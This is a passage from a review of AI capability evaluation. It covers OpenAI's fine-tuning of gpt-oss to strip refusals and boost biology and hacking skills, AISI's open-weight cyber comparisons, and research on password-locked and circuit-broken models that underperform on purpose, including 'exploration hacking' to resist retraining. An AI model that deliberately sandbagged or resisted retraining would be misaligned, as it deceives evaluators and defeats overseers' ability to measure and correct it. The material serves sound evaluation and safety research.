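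Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company fine-tuned the model to be better at harmful tasks. They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

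The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it further on specialist material and web browsing for biology, and on 264 capture-the-flag challenges for hacking.

On a set of written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused them all. A version fine-tuned to remove the refusals beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

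OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold, and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 only once, by one point, and usually matched or slightly beat the best of the open-weight models. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four more biology tests, on which gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

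The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. It still did worse than o3 on every test, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The fine-tuned model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field.

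This test is much more informative than counting how often the released model refuses. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. But the result is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software fairly simple, and that putting the filtered biology documents back might have helped. They didn't test other kinds of tampering, such as merging the model with another one, though Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for a full assessment. Because nobody can withdraw the released model, attackers can keep trying with methods invented after 2025.

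The comparison with other open-weight models is also uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. The others would probably have done better with the same fine-tuning, so the test may exaggerate how much danger gpt-oss added. A more serious problem is that each company can compare its model with the previous release and claim that it adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases could still reach a dangerous level, so developers should also judge the absolute risk.

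The test also provided evidence about filtering in a much larger model. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities. After OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected without the cut. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. But the filtering was much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half of the biology papers can still learn most of what the full set contains, especially when papers repeat one another.

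### AISI's view of open-weight safeguards

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open-weight models with the best closed ones at hacking. AISI describes releasing a highly capable open-weight model as a persistent and irreversible risk, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. It also says refusal training is often easy to reverse.

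AISI had almost nothing to reverse in its own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when it had to work out how a program functioned without the source code, but it complied after a few more attempts. The scores are therefore closer to the models' unrestricted capability than Fable 5's scores would be to its own if it were tested with its filters on. They probably still underestimate that capability slightly, because AISI made no special effort to elicit it.

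GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open-weight model that AISI tested. It did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months during most of 2025.

AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar skills become available without the same safeguards. If a gap of 4 to 7 months also held for Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, an open-weight model would match it between August and November that year. AISI cautions against predicting this from its results, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

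## Models weakened on purpose to test the evaluators

AISI's scores for open-weight models were probably slight underestimates, but AISI couldn't know by how much, because nobody knows the highest scores those models can reach. Researchers have avoided this problem by training a capable model to do badly while keeping a way to restore its ability. An evaluator who doesn't have that way of restoring it then tries to raise the model's score, and the researchers compare the result with the model's score at full ability.

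### How a password lock works

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, collected answers from a capable model and a much weaker one. They then fine-tuned the capable model to reproduce its own answers when a question came with a password and the weaker model's answers when it didn't.

In the researchers' programming experiment, the capable model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. Someone who tested the locked model without the password would have seen poor code. The researchers could add the password, run the same test again and measure the difference.

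A password can be any feature of the prompt. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made a model that did badly at hacking challenges when its tool list was indented by the usual four spaces, and better when it was indented by two.

Other researchers have trained models to give wrong answers rather than to imitate a weak model. This is easier to notice on a multiple-choice test than a good imitation, because it can push the score well below chance. Blind guessing scores 25% when there are four options, so a model that consistently scores 4% must be recognising the right answers in order to avoid them.

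Hofstätter and colleagues made a tougher password-locked model for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). As Le and colleagues describe it, the team added circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's activations whenever the password is missing. A plain password lock trains the model to change only its answers, while circuit breaking also trains it to change the computation behind them.

Because the researchers know the score with and without the password, they can express an evaluator's success as a share of what was hidden:

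share recovered = (elicited − locked) / (unlocked − locked)

Suppose a model scores 20% when locked and 70% with the password, and an evaluator raises its locked score to 55%. The evaluator has recovered (55 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 70% of the hidden ability.

The share of lost performance that a method recovers means little when the loss is small. In one of Le and colleagues' side experiments, an instruction to underperform lowered a model's score only from 90% to 86% on a test of 100 questions. Their method recovered 100% of the difference, which was four questions.

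### What a few examples recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct answers usually undid the lock quickly. When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a mathematics solution, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter gives the model much less information about how to answer than a whole program does.

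The quality of the examples also mattered. When trained on a mediocre model's answers, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed far below its own unlocked score, however many examples it received. The researchers pointed out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

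If an evaluator has no good examples but can recognise a right answer, she can use reinforcement learning and reward the model's successes. This recovered most of the model's programming ability. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it almost never solved a problem, which left few successes to reward.

Taylor and colleagues, a team from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tried similar methods on larger models. They locked two copies of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. One copy, Cedar, imitated a much smaller Llama on nearly everything, while the other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges. Fine-tuning on one correct example of the task restored both to at least their unlocked performance.

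The example had to come from a task on which the model was underperforming. Training Cedar on one test generally raised its scores on others, but this didn't work for Oak, whose lock covered only one kind of task. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect, since neither was refusing any.

Prompting was an unreliable way to detect locked models. An evaluation team that didn't know which models had locks tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. Cedar, which was locked, improved less than some models without locks.

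Fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores. Training on one example raised an unlocked model's score by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the example contained a sequence of moves that beat it. A higher score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that anyone had suppressed the ability.

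Fine-tuning can also exaggerate how much ability was hidden. It raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. By the formula, the evaluators recovered about 270% of the hidden ability, so much of the gain was probably new learning.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

An evaluator who only writes prompts can never be sure that a better prompt doesn't exist, so her best result is a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that she should also alter the model's parameters or activations. They compare this to designing a building for much heavier loads than it will have to carry.

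They tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, separately applying eight methods of unlearning dangerous biology. The original model scored 70% on the WMDP biology questions. The best versions from each method averaged about 28%. The most successful of five prompting attacks raised that average to 32%, and the most successful of six attacks that tampered with the model's internals raised it to 61%. By the recovery formula, prompting recovered 11% of the lost score and tampering recovered 79%.

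Fine-tuning usually exceeded the best prompting attack, so Che and colleagues recommend it as a conservative estimate of the danger from prompts, more likely to be too high than too low. Tampering tests are therefore useful even for a model that outsiders can only prompt, because they give some warning of what a prompt nobody has yet invented might achieve. But they don't give a true upper bound. Some of the 79% may also come from new learning, since several of the attacks trained the model on biology papers.

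The estimate is conservative only if the tampering works, and it sometimes fails. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where simple prompting beat every attack on the parameters.

### Two sets of results from 2026

According to Le and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but that only fine-tuning worked for writing code and that steering the model's activations failed. Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because Hofstätter's team applied it incorrectly.

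Their own method, reference-grafting, compares a model's activations with and without the password. The difference gives a direction, and the position of the activations along that direction shows whether the model is locked. The researchers set this position to its unlocked value in a few layers, rather than nudging the activations along the direction. This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the parameters, which an earlier team had proposed to disrupt a lock, recovered at most 3%.

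Measurements on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, show why a small shift isn't enough to restore accuracy. The model's position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the locked position to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, moves it only 29% of the way, where accuracy is still low.

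An ordinary evaluator could not have got these results, because the method needs a sample of the model's honest behaviour, which the researchers obtained with the password. Two matched pairs were enough to recover 97%. When the researchers tried to find the direction without a password on one model, they recovered only about 28%.

Niyigaba and colleagues worked without the password. They identified attention heads, the components that relate one word to another in a language model, whose activity became less coordinated with related heads when the model underperformed. They then trained small adjustments to these heads on correct answers. Since they couldn't observe a locked model answering honestly, they substituted prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's reply so that it goes on to give the correct answer.

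They compared methods on locked versions of Mistral, a French open-weight model. Each locked version came in a base form, trained only to predict text, and an instruct form, trained further to follow instructions. The figures are percentage accuracy, with the standard deviation over five trials for methods that involve chance.

| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
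|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise | 15.6 ± 2.8 | 15.5 ± 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| Light fine-tuning | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 34.0 ± 10.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.7 | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 39.2 ± 5.8 |

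Niyigaba and colleagues write that their method recovers most of the suppressed ability in the password-locked models, but readers can't check this because they don't report the locked and unlocked scores of these four models. If the password-locked base model scored 10% when locked and 60% with the password, their method's 52% would mean it recovered about 85% of the suppressed ability. If the score with the password were 90%, the share recovered would be about 53%.

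The low scores for fine-tuning are surprising, since it worked so well for Greenblatt's and Le's teams. Niyigaba and colleagues took their examples from MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples on that test, but Niyigaba and colleagues used just four in their main experiments on other models. They don't name the test behind the table, but if it wasn't MMLU, the examples also came from the wrong task, which had been enough to make fine-tuning fail on Oak. Fine-tuning might have done much better with more suitable examples.

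### Why a method that opens one lock fails on another

Noise is supposed to reveal a hidden ability because the behaviour that hides it may be more fragile than the ability. That seems to be true when a prompt tells a model to underperform. When Niyigaba and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B such an instruction, noise raised its MMLU score from about 27% to 56%. In the password-locked models, training had built the underperformance into the parameters, and noise left their scores below the 25% expected from guessing.

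Prompting can also lower a weakened model's score. Putting five worked examples in the prompt worked as well as any other technique on the password-locked Mistral models. But when a larger Mistral model was instructed to underperform, the same technique lowered its MMLU score from about 24% to 16%.

Le and colleagues found a possible reason in the models' activations. The direction that marks underperformance is almost the same across subjects, so they could find it with school science questions and use it to recover hidden knowledge of dangerous biology. But the direction depends on how the model came to underperform. One taken from a model told to do badly recovered almost nothing from a password-locked model. An evaluator who doesn't know why a model underperforms therefore can't count on a method that worked on another model.

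Circuit breaking defeats reference-grafting for a different reason. It disrupts the activations each time the model runs, so later layers undo a fixed correction made in earlier ones. Le and colleagues built a circuit-broken model in which grafting made the score slightly worse (a recovery of −11%) and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The model still had the ability, since the password restored nearly all of it.

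Circuit breaking doesn't always make a model harder to unlock. Full fine-tuning worked far better on Niyigaba and colleagues' circuit-broken base model than on the password-locked one. Results also depend on how researchers score the answers. On one of Hofstätter's own circuit-broken models, grafting appeared to recover 89% when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share that counted as real recovery was 35%. Written explanations are therefore the better test for an evaluator who is worried about what a model could explain to someone.

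### What the spread between trials means for one test

After light fine-tuning, the password-locked base model scored 39% on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points. Guessing gives 25%, so suppose an evaluator treats any score above 30% as a sign of hidden ability. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single run will fall short of 30% about 22% of the time, and she will wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden ability. Three independent runs will all fall short only about 1% of the time.

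Full fine-tuning is worse, averaging 28% with a standard deviation of 17 points. A single run misses the ability more than half the time, and all three runs in a set of three miss it about 16% of the time. These figures are rough because the spread is estimated from only five trials.

When the concern is misuse, evaluators should also report the best of several runs rather than the average, because someone trying to unlock a model would keep only the best attempt. The highest of several scores is partly luck, so evaluators should choose the best run on one set of questions and score it on another.

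### Are artificial locks like real suppression?

The main objection to this research is that a password lock may be a poor model of the suppression evaluators will meet. A locked model follows a simple rule, which is to answer well only when given the password. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that a real model might hide an ability for more complicated reasons. Their locked models also usually learned their strong answers from a copy of the capable model that the researchers had specially trained for the task, which may have made the skill easier to elicit than usual. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

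Artificial locks could also be harder to deal with in some ways. A model that decides to underperform may reveal this in its written reasoning, as in the experiment where a model wrote that it needed to do badly. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so there was no such reasoning for an evaluator to find.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether their locks were weak because they had added them late. They trained models from scratch on a toy task, applying a series of simple functions to four numbers. Models locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. All of them were eventually unlocked, but at 18 million parameters they were far smaller than commercial models.

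Le and colleagues replied more directly by using reinforcement learning to train a model without a password or examples of bad answers to copy. They rewarded wrong answers when the prompt suggested that the model was taking a test, and right answers otherwise. They varied the wording of the hint, so the model had to respond to its meaning. The trained model scored 85% without the hint and 4% with it, even when the wording was new. Grafting recovered 99% of the difference, and 101% and 95% in two models from other families.

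This is good evidence that the earlier results didn't depend on an artificial switch in the prompt. But the researchers still decided what to reward, and the three models were small, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. When they trained a version to underperform while writing answers freely instead of choosing a letter, grafting failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four attempts. Le and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their method would work on underperformance that arises naturally.

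Reference-grafting has also not been tested on a model whose developer deliberately suppressed a skill. Anthropic, for example, tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skill. If no prompt restores that skill, reference-grafting would have no honest behaviour to copy without an earlier version of the model.

### What an evaluator may claim after failing

An evaluator who fails to raise a model's score learns that her methods didn't work on that model. How much this lowers the chance that the model has a hidden ability depends on how often the same methods succeed on models that do have one.

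She can measure this by locking copies of the same model herself, if she is able to retrain it, and giving them to colleagues who don't have the password. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that the original model is hiding an ability, and her colleagues unlock nine copies out of ten. If her methods would work equally well on the original, a failure lowers her estimate to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

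If real suppression is harder to undo and the methods would succeed only 30% of the time, the same failure leaves her estimate at about 41%. She can't tell from the test on locked copies which figure is right, so she should vary the locks, including at least one trained by reinforcement learning and one that uses circuit breaking.

Her claim should then name the methods, the number and source of the examples, the number of runs, the highest score and the share recovered from each type of lock. She could write that ten runs of fine-tuning on 300 expert answers never raised the score above 31%, and that the same procedure recovered over 90% in most of the copies she had locked. She could add that someone with similar skill and resources would probably fail too, but not that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI set similar bounds for gpt-oss by defining an attacker's budget before testing it.

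The claim is weakest for skills at which a model may surpass every human expert, because nobody can then write good examples for fine-tuning. The evaluator would have to rely on reinforcement learning, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can train a model to avoid those successes and so resist the retraining, although fine-tuning on good examples still restored its ability quickly.
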